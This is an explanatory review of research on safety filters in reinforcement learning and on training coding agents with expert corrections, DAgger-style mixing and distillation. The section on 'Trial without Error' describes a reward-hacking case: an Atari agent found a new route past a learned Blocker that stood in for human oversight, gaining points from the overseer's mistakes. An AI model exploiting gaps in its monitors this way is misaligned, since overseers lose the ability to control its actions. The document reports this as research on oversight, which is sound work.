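The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later accident that any policy could achieve from s′. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of starting a skid, and even the best driver would crash in half of those skids. If there is no other danger, the risk is 5%, and a filter with a 1% threshold blocks the action. If every action exceeds the threshold, the filter allows only the least risky one.

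A filter can remove unsafe options before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that it may bias learning, because the agent proposes one action and sees the result of another.

Replacing an unsafe action can also hide how unsafe it was. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem action aliasing. Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed towards a wall to 0.5 metres per second. Whether the robot proposes 0.6 or 3, it moves at 0.5 and earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the safer proposal.

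### A filter removed after training

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested this in a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and wins by eating all the apples of its colour first, or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the filter estimated the risk of a collision over the next 15 steps and blocked the corridors where that risk was too high.

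The most demanding test used an agent that earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, which encouraged it to take risks near its opponent. It lost 100 points for a defeat and 50 for a tie. The researchers trained four versions for 270,000 steps each. One had no filter, and another had a filter that blocked any action with a risk above 1%. The other two had filters with thresholds of 1% and 50%, and also lost 100 points for every action the filter blocked at a crossing, whether or not they had tried to take it. Each version then played 1,000 games without a filter and 1,000 with the 1% filter.

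| Training | Wins without the filter | Wins with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 870 | 913 |
| Strict filter | 698 | 906 |
| Strict filter and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient filter and penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the filter on, the agents lost only when the opponent finished its apples first, never through a collision. Their results were too similar to indicate which agent would do best without it. When the filter was removed, the agent that had trained behind it won 208 fewer games, compared with 43 fewer for the agent that had trained without it. Training rewards were also misleading, because all three filtered agents earned more than the unfiltered one.

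The researchers attribute the filtered agent's losses to the lack of negative rewards for blocked actions. Penalizing those actions helped but didn't close the gap. They think this may be because the penalties applied to moves made some way before any collision. They recommend keeping the filter on when the agent is deployed.

### A filter removed during training

A designer may still want to remove a filter because it is too cautious. Carr and colleagues tested one task in which a rover had to cross a grid without running out of power. When attempts were very short, the filter sent the rover back to recharge so early that it didn't reach its goal in time. An unfiltered rover often reached the goal by risking an empty battery.

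This was one of six tasks in which the agent could see only part of its situation. Others involved crossing a maze of traps from an uncertain starting point and getting past patrolling robots. The filter tracked every state the agent might be in and blocked any action that could make a safe route impossible from any of them. In the removal tests, the agent also received this list of possible states.

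Training lasted 5,000 episodes, or attempts. In two conditions, the researchers began removing the filter after 1,000 episodes. In one they switched it off at once, and in the other they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. An episode could contain at most one violation of the safety rule, so the figures below are counts of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

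| Filter | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept | 0 | 0 |

The filter prevented all violations during the first 1,000 episodes, so the 1,867 violations after sudden removal occurred in the other 4,000, a rate of about 47%. The rate was 63% for agents that never had a filter and below 1% after gradual removal.

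### Why the two experiments disagree

In Snake, agents that had trained behind a filter did worse without it than an agent that never had one, but in Carr and colleagues' tasks they did better. An important difference is that the Snake researchers tested fixed policies, which could not learn from their collisions, so their result measures only what an agent knew when it lost the filter. Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning while the filter faded or after it had gone, so their results also include what the agents learned afterwards.

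The unfiltered agents used for comparison also differed greatly between the studies. The one in Snake became a strong player and experienced many collisions. Carr and colleagues' unfiltered agents often failed to learn their tasks because rewards were rare. In the maze, an unfiltered agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a filtered one reached the goal after about 47. A filtered agent could therefore find a successful route before the filter was removed, and following that route would keep it away from many dangers.

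These differences don't explain why gradual removal worked so much better than sudden removal. Agents that lost the filter suddenly had far more accidents to learn from, yet they still had 502 violations after learning. Those that lost it gradually had only 27 accidents on average and then almost none. They may have learned mostly from success. When the filter was off for a step and the agent chose a safe action that led to a reward, training would make that action more likely and the unsafe alternatives less likely. Another possibility is that the fading filter gave them more time to practise the task under protection.

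Two more tests would help separate these explanations. Researchers could delay the sudden removal of the filter so that both groups get the same amount of filtered practice. They could also pause learning at intervals during the gradual removal and test the policy without the filter. The answer also matters for language-model agents, because some methods for training them phase out an expert in a similar way.

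The average over six tasks also does not show the differences between them. In one task, the agent had to escape from a faster robot, and the filter often did not restrict the agent's choices, so removing the filter would have changed little.

### Penalties that grow with the size of the correction

More recent experiments suggest that the design of the penalty affects how well an agent performs without its filter. The Snake agents lost 100 points for any blocked action, whether it was slightly too risky or almost certain to cause a crash. If the penalty is proportional to the correction, larger errors receive larger penalties, which also addresses action aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents with proportional penalties have often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none.

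Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested proportional penalties on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The drone earned up to one point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the path. The filter simulated the drone's motion over the next 20 steps and made the smallest change to its commands that would keep it within limits on position, speed and tilt. The penalty was the squared size of this change multiplied by a weight. Each score below excludes the penalties and is averaged over five training runs.

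| Penalty weight | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the two smaller weights, the drones flew well with the filter but could barely follow the path without it. They seem to have relied on the filter for control as well as safety. With the larger weights, removing the filter hardly changed the average score, although at a weight of 10 the scores varied much more.

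Without the filter, every policy broke the safety limits, even those that scored well, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. The task encouraged violations because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly had to leave the area. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter even when training includes penalties.

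Penalties did more for safety in a simpler task. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to cross a flat area without hitting obstacles or walls. If h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, v the robot's velocity and α a positive constant, the filter enforces

∇h · v ≥ −αh.

The left side is the rate at which the distance changes. The rule therefore limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, and the limit falls as the robot gets closer. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres away. When a proposed velocity breaks the rule, the filter changes the velocity by the smallest amount that satisfies the rule.

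The penalty has two parts, both based on what the robot proposed rather than what the filter let it do. One is how far the proposal breaks the rule. The other grows with the difference between the proposed and corrected velocities, up to a maximum. The researchers tested the trained policies in 1,000 random layouts, with no further learning.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
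|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

As in Snake, the robot that had trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than one that had trained with no protection. Adding the penalty prevented most of the drop. Training with the penalty alone worked almost as well as training with both, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. The filter's clearer benefits were faster learning and fewer accidents during training. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion in training, the gap between using both and using the penalty alone grew to about four percentage points.

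Besides the proportional penalties, this probably worked better than in Snake because the robot's risk should be easier to learn. It depends on the robot's current speed and its distance from fixed obstacles, while the risk in a Snake corridor also depends on where the opponent will go.

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, then ran the real robot without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when the operator's commands would have sent it into them, and climbed steps 0.3 metres high. With a policy trained without the filter or the penalty, the robot caught its feet on those steps. These demonstrations did not measure how often the robot would fail.

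### The case for keeping the filter

A penalty large enough to make an agent safe without the filter can also make it too cautious. In the drone experiment, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 reduced the score with the filter on from 214.1 to 202.4. *FAITH* (2026) avoids this trade-off by leaving safety out of the reward and keeping the filter on after training. Its agents learn to work with the filter's corrections, so a test without the filter would put them in a situation they were not meant to handle.

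Training without a filter does not guarantee safety either. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tasks, an unfiltered agent that had to cross slippery ground beside lava learned to reach the goal fairly well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), unfiltered agents had fewer accidents as they learned, while a filter with a mathematical guarantee allowed none in five training runs on each of two tasks. That guarantee depends on how accurately the filter models the environment, and for many tasks no suitable model exists.

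### When a program replaces the human who blocks

A person can block dangerous actions without a formal model, but can't watch an agent for millions of steps. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to solve this by training a program to take over the blocking from the human. Automatic checks now replace human approval for some coding agents in a similar way.

A human watched an agent learn an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would cause a "catastrophe". The researchers defined a different catastrophe for each game:

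- In Pong, the agent moved its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it shot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it lost a life on the first level.

The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, on the human's decisions. The Blocker replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed, and the researchers meant it to stay on permanently.

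In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe. In Pong, it also worked on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing catastrophes.

For comparison, the researchers trained other agents whose catastrophic actions were blocked by a human at first, but later only penalised. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents that had never had oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain by causing a catastrophe, so the agents had no reward incentive to keep causing them.

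Saunders and colleagues traced the problem in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once an agent avoids catastrophes, its recent experience contains few examples of them. To test this, the researchers counted how often an agent behind the Blocker attempted a catastrophic action, and found about 0.012 attempts per game while it was learning and 0.003 when they stopped its learning. An agent that always took its preferred action made more attempts while learning, about 0.079 per game, and none after learning stopped, so random choices were not the main cause. Continued learning can help an agent adapt to the loss of a filter, as Carr and colleagues found, but it can also make the agent forget what it learned about safety.

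The Blocker failed in Road Runner. If the agent died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where points were easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to catch it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers think the Blocker missed these deaths because they didn't look like its training examples.

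The Blocker, which supplied the corrections, faced covariate shift because it had learned from states reached by a beginner, and the agent's later policy reached different ones. The agent also had an incentive to find the Blocker's mistakes because they earned it points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and then retrained it. This reduced the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The rate without oversight was 0.005.

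More human labels might have helped, but they can be expensive to collect. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's time as

time per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per example. After the agent learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one in only about every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days, so it is harder to train a replacement for the supervisor once the agent behaves well.

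Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes. A later version of *UniIntervene* instead trains the intervention system and the robot's policy together, so that the system can adapt as the robot improves. A human can still take over if the intervention system misses something.

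## Coding agents whose attempts are finished by a stronger model

A supervisor who sees a coding agent going wrong can block its next command, or take over and finish the job, as people do with robots. Lauffer and colleagues use the second approach in a training method called on-policy expert corrections. The learner starts to fix a bug, the expert completes the fix, and the learner trains on what the expert did. In their experiments, the expert is always a stronger language model, never a person.

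The main test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the developers fixed it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem has two sets of tests that the agent can't see. One set fails until the bug is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works. The agent solves the problem only if its change passes every test.

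### Measuring how far a learner drifts from its expert

Lauffer and colleagues first asked whether covariate shift happens in coding agents at all. They studied two learners, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Both had learned by behaviour cloning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in early 2025. The researchers picked ten bug-fixing tasks at random, collected 50 attempts from each model, and compared the learners with Claude turn by turn:

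1. An embedding model turned the history of each attempt, up to a given turn, into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Histories with similar content get similar vectors.
2. For each turn, the researchers took groups of ten vectors from the learner and ten from the expert, and fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each group.
3. They calculated the Fréchet distance between the learner's Gaussian and the expert's, and averaged the result over all the pairs of groups.

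If the vectors had only one dimension, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the squared Fréchet distance would be

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

It is zero only when the two distributions have the same centre and spread. The version for 4,096 dimensions also compares how the numbers vary together.

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Ten vectors are very few for fitting a distribution in so many dimensions, and attempts by any one model also spread out over time, so the researchers compared groups of Claude's attempts with each other. That distance stayed low throughout. The learners therefore reached histories unlike the ones they had trained on, even though they had been trained to copy Claude.

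This drift is much weaker evidence about errors. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a post on the work, Lauffer points out that a learner can end up with a very different history just by approaching the problem differently, without any outright mistake. He also notes that the two learners drifted by similar amounts. Yet the larger one solves more than twice as many problems on SWE-bench Verified, so the amount of drift is a poor guide to how often an agent fails.

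The upward slope could also have causes other than one mistake making the next more likely. Each vector covers the whole history, so early differences remain at turn 40 alongside later ones. The distance could therefore grow even if the learner departed from the expert's behaviour at the same rate on every turn. The attempts still running at turn 40 may also be on different tasks for the learner than for the expert.

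### Handing over partway through

The method collects its training data as follows:

1. A program picks a turn at random from the first 30 or so.
2. The learner works on the task until that turn.
3. The expert takes over with the full history. The program rewrites prompts and tool calls into the format the expert normally uses, but doesn't tell the expert that another model did the earlier work.
4. The expert continues until it submits a fix or runs out of turns.
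5. The researchers discard the attempt if the fix fails any test, or if the learner submitted its own fix before the handover. They also remove attempts full of repeated actions.
6. The learner trains on the expert's turns only.

The last step is called masking. If the expert takes over at turn k and the attempt ends at turn n, the training loss is

−(log π(aₖ | sₖ) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ)),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the learner gives to the action taken at turn t, given the history sₜ. The learner's own turns remain in the history, so it sees its earlier mistakes as input, but the training doesn't teach it to make them again. Without masking, the sum would start at turn 1.

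Lauffer gives two practical reasons for not using the original DAgger, in which the expert only labels the learner's turns. Tests can check a finished fix but not a single suggested command, so they couldn't filter the expert's advice. An expert that advises on every turn also has to process a long, unfamiliar history from scratch each time, whereas an expert that takes over does this only once.

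Having the expert finish the attempt gives up DAgger's theoretical guarantee, which depends on labels for states the learner reached. If the handover comes at turn 10 of a 40-turn attempt, only the expert's first decision responds to a history that the learner produced alone. After that, the expert increasingly responds to the results of its own work. The data also go out of date as the learner trains, because the improved learner no longer makes quite the same mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds of collection, as in DAgger, might help.

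Handing over to the expert helped on the training tasks. One pass through 2,308 tasks had a success rate of 62.3% with the expert stepping in, compared with 36% for the 32-billion-parameter learner working alone. Breaking down the 62.3% by the turn at which the expert took over would measure compounding error better than the Fréchet distance does. If the expert could rescue most attempts at turn 5 but far fewer attempts at the same tasks at turn 25, the learner's early work would be making the tasks harder to solve.

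### A bug the learner had already seen

The session with 29 wasted turns shows what the method adds to the training data. The task concerned yamllint, a program that checks configuration files for errors. Users can tell it to ignore certain files, and the documentation suggested they could do this with a list of patterns, but the list had no effect.

With its second command, the learner searched the code for "ignore" and found the right file, `config.py`, which it opened two turns later. It then read through the program's other main files in blocks of 50 lines, twice requesting lines beyond the end of a file, and returned to `config.py`. After reaching the end, it started again on a file it had already read. By then it had viewed the faulty code several times, but it never identified the fault or tried a change.

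Claude took over in the middle of this second reading and used its first two actions to view the remaining lines of `config.py`. On the third, it identified two places where the code accepted only a single piece of text, not a list. It wrote a short script that reproduced the error, changed both places, and ran the script again. The error was gone, but some files that should have been ignored still weren't. Claude spent many more turns finding out why, partly because its own test script was misleading, and finally ran the project's full set of tests.

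A complete attempt by Claude probably wouldn't have included this situation, because Claude would have diagnosed the bug sooner. The corrected attempt shows a long, fruitless history followed by a way out, which is to stop reading, state a cause, and test it. Less desirably, it also trains the learner to read a little further, because Claude's first two turns are part of the training data.

### What training on corrections achieved

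The learner in the larger experiment was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, which had already trained on 2,000 complete attempts by Claude. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of further attempts and tested each copy alone.

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert attempts | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 complete attempts | 39.0% |
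| 961 corrected and 2,000 complete attempts | 40.0% |

Training on a mixture of complete and corrected attempts worked better than training on either kind alone. The second and fourth rows use almost the same number of attempts, and replacing about a third of the complete attempts with corrected ones raised the score by four percentage points, or 20 problems. With 500 problems, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about three points if the results are independent, so this gap isn't conclusive by itself. But training on 961 attempts of each kind also solved 23 more problems than training on 2,000 complete attempts.

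The comparison with other people's models is less secure. SWE-smith-LM-32B's developers trained it on about 5,000 complete Claude attempts and reported a score of 40.2%, slightly above the best result here. When Lauffer and colleagues ran that model in their own setup, it scored 36.4%. Their figure is plausible, because their own learner reached 36.0% after training on the same number of complete attempts in two stages. If their figure is right, the gap comes from how the two teams ran the test, the improvement from corrections is real, and small differences in setup can matter as much as the training method.

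OpenAI reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because one of OpenAI's models did not solve them reliably, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those reviewed. Some tests rejected correct fixes because, for example, a new function didn't have the expected name. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. These flaws make it hard to say what 40% means in absolute terms, but they should matter less when comparing copies of one learner that all took the same test.

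By February 2026, the best models scored 80.9%. The learners in this study were much weaker, and a stronger learner might make fewer of the mistakes that corrections address.

### Whether the learner became better at recovering

A higher pass rate doesn't show that the learner recovers better from its own mistakes, because the corrected attempts may only have taught it to write better fixes. Lauffer and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5, read the last 20 turns of each failed attempt and assign a cause for the failure, which gives a rough way to check for better recovery.

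Getting stuck in a loop, as in the yamllint session, is the most relevant failure here. The published percentages imply that loops accounted for about 12% of failures before the further training, about 9% after training on 3,000 complete attempts, and about 10% after training on the best mix with corrections. So corrections don't seem to have reduced loops any more than ordinary copying did, even though they included examples of an expert getting out of one. An automatic judge classified the failures. It can misclassify them, and it did not check for mistakes that the agent made and then repaired.

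The researchers also did not check whether corrections helped more on long tasks, as one would expect if corrections reduce compounding error. The evidence that corrections are useful training data is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help by addressing covariate shift.

### Why some successful attempts make a learner worse

The score from the best mix of data depended on masking and on the filter for repetitive attempts. Without masking, the 32-billion-parameter learner solved 31.8% of problems, almost the same as before the further training. Removing the filter reduced the score to 36.4%.

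The first result means that training on the learner's own turns cancelled nearly all the benefit of training on the expert's. GPT-5 attributed 47% of the wrong fixes submitted by the unmasked learner to not following the instructions, compared with 24% for the masked learner. Similarly, training the learner entirely on its own successful attempts made it much worse. An attempt can pass every test and still contain many bad decisions, and training on the whole attempt reinforces them all.

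The repetition filter removes an attempt if the agent takes exactly the same action three times in a row, or uses a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row. It should have removed the yamllint session, in which the learner did little but view files for more than 20 turns, but the researchers present that session as an example from their training data. The filter is still needed with masking because the expert can also repeat itself, and each repeated command becomes another training example that pushes the learner in the same direction. A repetitive attempt can still pass the tests if the task is easy enough.

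Repetition was more common in the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter learner, where the expert was a 32-billion-parameter open model instead of Claude. These are the results on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of problems from the same source:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter learner | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before corrections | 13.3% |
| With corrections | 17% |
| With corrections but no masking | 17% |
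| With corrections but no repetition filter | 11% |

The filter removed only 8.5% of the attempts, but leaving them in made the learner worse than it was at the start. Masking made no difference for a learner of this size. The researchers do not establish why masking mattered so much for the larger learner. The eight-point gap for that learner is too large to be explained by chance in the test problems, but it could still depend on the particular training run.

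The small learner's final score on SWE-bench Verified was 20.8%. Lauffer and colleagues calculate that corrections improved on behaviour cloning by a relative 14% for the small learner and 13% for the large one. The expert was an ordinary open model, so the method doesn't seem to require one of the best models available.

### When the expert should take over

Lauffer and colleagues divided their corrected attempts into three groups to test whether the timing of the handover matters. For each group, they trained a copy of the large learner on 372 attempts from that group and the same 372 complete expert attempts.

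| Turn of the handover | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | 31.0% |
| 7–15 | 32.4% |
| 16–30 | 32.6% |

The researchers conclude that later handovers help more, but the first and last groups differ by only eight problems out of 500, well within the range of chance. None of the three scores is far from the 31.2% that the learner achieved with no further training. The conclusion does fit the growth in the Fréchet distance, since a late handover gives the learner examples from histories that the expert would rarely produce. It also fits the result for the drawer-opening robot, which learned more from takeovers at step 80 than at the start.

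Task difficulty may also differ between the groups. A handover at turn 25 can happen only if the learner is still working by then, which is more likely on a hard task or when the learner is stuck. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) shows mathematically that long attempts supply more handovers than short ones when the handover turn is drawn uniformly from a fixed range and attempts that end before it are discarded. For example, if there are 31 possible handover turns, and half the learner's attempts end after 5 turns while the other half last for more than 31, about 86% of the handovers will come from the long attempts. The paper's own rule chooses the turn after the attempt's length is known, so that each attempt counts equally.

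### How much of the job the expert needs to finish

Letting the expert finish the job is expensive. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested whether a few turns would be enough. The experts, again language models, took over partway through a learner's attempt, and the researchers either stopped them after a fixed number of turns or let them finish. The training data included all the experts' turns, whether or not the attempt would have succeeded.

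One of the three tests used 70 command-line tasks. The researchers first trained a learner with 8 billion parameters on 1,520 complete expert attempts, then trained a new copy on half of those attempts and 760 short expert takeovers. With three-turn takeovers, the new copy scored 7.7 percentage points higher than the first learner (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 13.7). It also did better than any learner trained only on complete attempts, even with ten times as many, and the expert's work cost 83% less than for the best of those learners. Single-turn takeovers were clearly worse than three-turn ones. Letting the expert finish was not clearly better than three turns, though the interval was wide enough to allow a difference of several points in either direction.

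The other tests involved answering questions by searching Wikipedia and doing household chores in a text-based simulation. In the question-answering test, where attempts were limited to five turns, two expert turns were about as good as letting the expert finish. In the household simulation, where attempts could last up to 50 turns, three expert turns were clearly too few, but five came within 1.8 points of letting the expert finish and used 22% less expert text. The right number of expert turns therefore depends on the task, and the researchers have no rule for choosing it in advance.

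These results support using corrections in tasks other than bug fixing. They also weaken an objection to Lauffer and colleagues' experiment, that corrected attempts may help only because they add variety. In the Wikipedia test, some learners trained on up to four complete expert attempts at the same questions, which also adds variety. The best of these learners still did slightly worse than a learner trained on two-turn takeovers.

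The follow-up found no clear benefit from discarding attempts that the expert failed to complete. Discarding them doesn't save money either, because the expert has already done the work by the time a test rejects it. Calling in the expert only on tasks where the learner had failed cut the cost of the expert's work by 30% in the Wikipedia test and 42% in the household simulation. When the researchers also dropped the last part of long takeovers, accuracy was about the same as with full, unfiltered takeovers. They suspect the late turns are poor examples to copy because they often show the expert struggling before it succeeds.

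## Coding agents whose expert is phased out during training

Lauffer and colleagues switched from learner to expert once in each attempt. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li and colleagues alternated between the two and reduced the expert's share of turns as training went on. This is the closest test of staged withdrawal on coding agents. The expert is again a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the learners are smaller models from the same family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

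### Two ways to share an attempt

Training lasted five rounds. In each round, the expert and the learner worked through 512 bug-fixing tasks together, and the learner then trained on the results. The researchers tried two ways of dividing the turns.

In the DAgger-style version, the expert takes each turn with probability β, the mixing rate. In a ten-turn task, with E for an expert turn and L for a learner turn, a typical attempt might run EELEEEELEE at β = 0.8 and ELEELLEELE at β = 0.6. The expert labels every turn, as in the original DAgger, so both attempts produce ten labels, but in different situations. By the tenth turn, the history contains an average of 1.8 learner turns at β = 0.8 and 3.6 at β = 0.6.

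The other version is named after AggreVaTe, an older imitation-learning method. The learner takes a random number of turns, up to 40, and then the expert finishes the task. Longer learner openings become more likely in later rounds. An attempt with a four-turn opening runs LLLLEEEEEE. It has as many learner turns as the β = 0.6 example, but they are consecutive, so the learner can go further off course before the expert takes over. Turn-by-turn mixing at β = 0.6 gives the learner the first four turns in fewer than 3% of attempts.

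Over the five rounds, β, the probability that the expert takes a given turn, was 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, although the paper describes it as decaying towards zero. The expert was still taking most of the turns when training ended, and the learner then lost all of its help at once. At β = 0.6, the learner takes every turn of a ten-turn task about once in 10,000 attempts. DAgger's guarantee requires the average β to approach zero, and here it was 0.72, so the guarantee doesn't explain the results.

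### Copying, rewards and distillation

Li and colleagues compared both versions with three other ways to train the same learners. In one of these, behaviour cloning, the expert attempted every training task alone, and the learner copied the 684 attempts that passed the tests.

Another was reinforcement learning from test results, using a method called GRPO. The learner tries each task eight times, and training shifts it towards the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all eight fail, the learner gains nothing from that task. A learner with an 11% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about 39% of the time. For this method, the researchers used a separate set of 293 moderately difficult tasks, on which the eight attempts were more likely to have different results.

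In on-policy distillation, the learner acts alone throughout training, so β is always zero. The expert doesn't suggest commands. It calculates how probable each token in the learner's output would have been if the expert were writing, and training moves the learner's probabilities towards the expert's. The usual measure of the difference is the reverse KL divergence,

D(π ‖ π*) = Σ π(x | c) log [π(x | c) / π*(x | c)],

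where π is the learner, π* the expert, c the text so far, and the sum runs over every possible next token x. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities.

Suppose the expert is equally likely to choose either of two search commands, each a single token, and the learner always chooses the first. The reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69. Forward KL swaps the two models in the formula, and is infinite here because the learner never issues the second command. Minimising reverse KL discourages the learner from doing things the expert would avoid, while minimising forward KL encourages it to cover everything the expert might do. Training on commands the expert wrote also encourages this coverage, on average.

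Distillation also needs the expert's token probabilities, which aren't available for many closed models. Both mixing methods need only the expert's commands.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The researchers tested every learner without the expert, on the 466 of the benchmark's 500 problems that would run on their system.

| Training | Solved, 4-billion learner | Solved, 8-billion learner |
|---|---|---|
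| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the expert | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger-style training beat distillation by 3.9 points (18 problems) for the smaller learner and by 3.6 points for the larger one. As in Lauffer and colleagues' experiment, gaps of this size aren't conclusive alone. However, DAgger-style training came first at both sizes, and again on 100 tasks held out from the training collection. Its lead over copying is larger, but copying also had less data. Distillation and both mixing methods collected 512 new attempts per round and discarded only those without a valid patch.

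A separate comparison used the smaller learner and gave each method the same number of training samples. After about 3,000 samples, DAgger-style and AggreVaTe-style training each solved 20% of a 100-problem subset of the benchmark, while distillation solved 13%. With more data, DAgger-style training reached 26%, while copying peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%. Li and colleagues attribute distillation's slow start to the learner's early attempts, which often go wrong so soon that the expert has only unproductive histories to comment on. Expert turns keep some of those attempts on track. With 100 problems, a seven-point gap could be due to chance.

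Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, assigned a cause to each of the smaller learner's failures. Before training, the learner submitted no patch in 48% of attempts. Copying, distillation and both kinds of mixing reduced this to below 3%. Among the submitted patches that failed, 20.3% had syntax or runtime errors after copying, 17.6% after distillation and 15.9% after DAgger-style training. The learner edited the wrong file least often after AggreVaTe-style training, in 15.7% of these failures, compared with 19.7% after DAgger-style training and 23.8% after copying.

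Among the attempts that ended without a patch, roughly two contained repetitive loops after DAgger-style training, compared with roughly three after distillation. These are 22.7% of about ten attempts and 44.3% of about seven, so the apparent halving in the rate reflects a difference of about one attempt.

### Divergence on the learner's own states

To check directly for covariate shift, Li and colleagues had the smaller learner attempt 100 tasks alone at several points in training and measured the reverse KL on the histories it reached. With copying, the average fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With either kind of mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. With distillation, the average was still near 0.126 after 3,000 samples, even though distillation trains the learner to reduce reverse KL.

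If the logarithms are natural, a value of 0.10 means that the tokens the learner writes are typically about 10% more probable under its own policy than under the expert's, and 0.126 means about 13%. These differences are small per token, but one turn can contain hundreds of tokens.

The researchers interpret the rise in divergence under copying as a sign of covariate shift. It could also be overfitting, since the learner trained repeatedly on the same few hundred attempts. Measuring the divergence on new attempts by the expert would help distinguish the two explanations. If it rose there as well, the learner would be getting worse at copying in general, not only in unfamiliar situations.

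A low divergence between expert and learner doesn't guarantee that the learner can choose the right action, either. In *ATOD*, Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026) studied distillation on household tasks in a text-based simulation and found that the divergence was smaller at later turns, though the learner remained uncertain. They suggest that a history full of mistakes can lead both models to make similar predictions. Averaging the divergence over a whole attempt may therefore make the learner's decisions look better than they are.

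### Expert-written commands or expert turns

In DAgger-style training, unlike on-policy distillation, the expert takes some of the turns and writes out full commands as labels instead of scoring the learner's words. Li and colleagues did not test these two differences separately or compare the declining β with a constant one, so their results don't show how much the decline contributed.

Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, separated the source of the history from the source of the action. Their expert was a copy of the learner that also received written advice about the task. They trained three models on four kinds of task: answering questions with tools, office work, household chores and online shopping. Averaging their 12 success rates for each combination gives:

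| | Expert writes the action | Expert scores the learner's action |
|---|---|---|
| History from the expert | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| History from the learner | 77.1% | 68.9% |

The best combination is the one central to DAgger, in which the expert writes the action for a situation the learner created. It came first in 10 of the 12 cases, while on-policy distillation, at the bottom right, came last in all 12. On the learner's histories, having the expert write the action added eight points. When the expert wrote the actions, switching from the expert's histories to the learner's added only two. This suggests that much of the advantage Li and colleagues found over distillation may come from the expert's written commands.

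Scoring works badly partly because each prediction has to follow from what the learner has already written. For one model, the share of appropriate actions fell from 80.2% to 56.2% when the expert had to continue from the learner's reasoning and the first half of its command, at which point the expert could no longer choose a different command.

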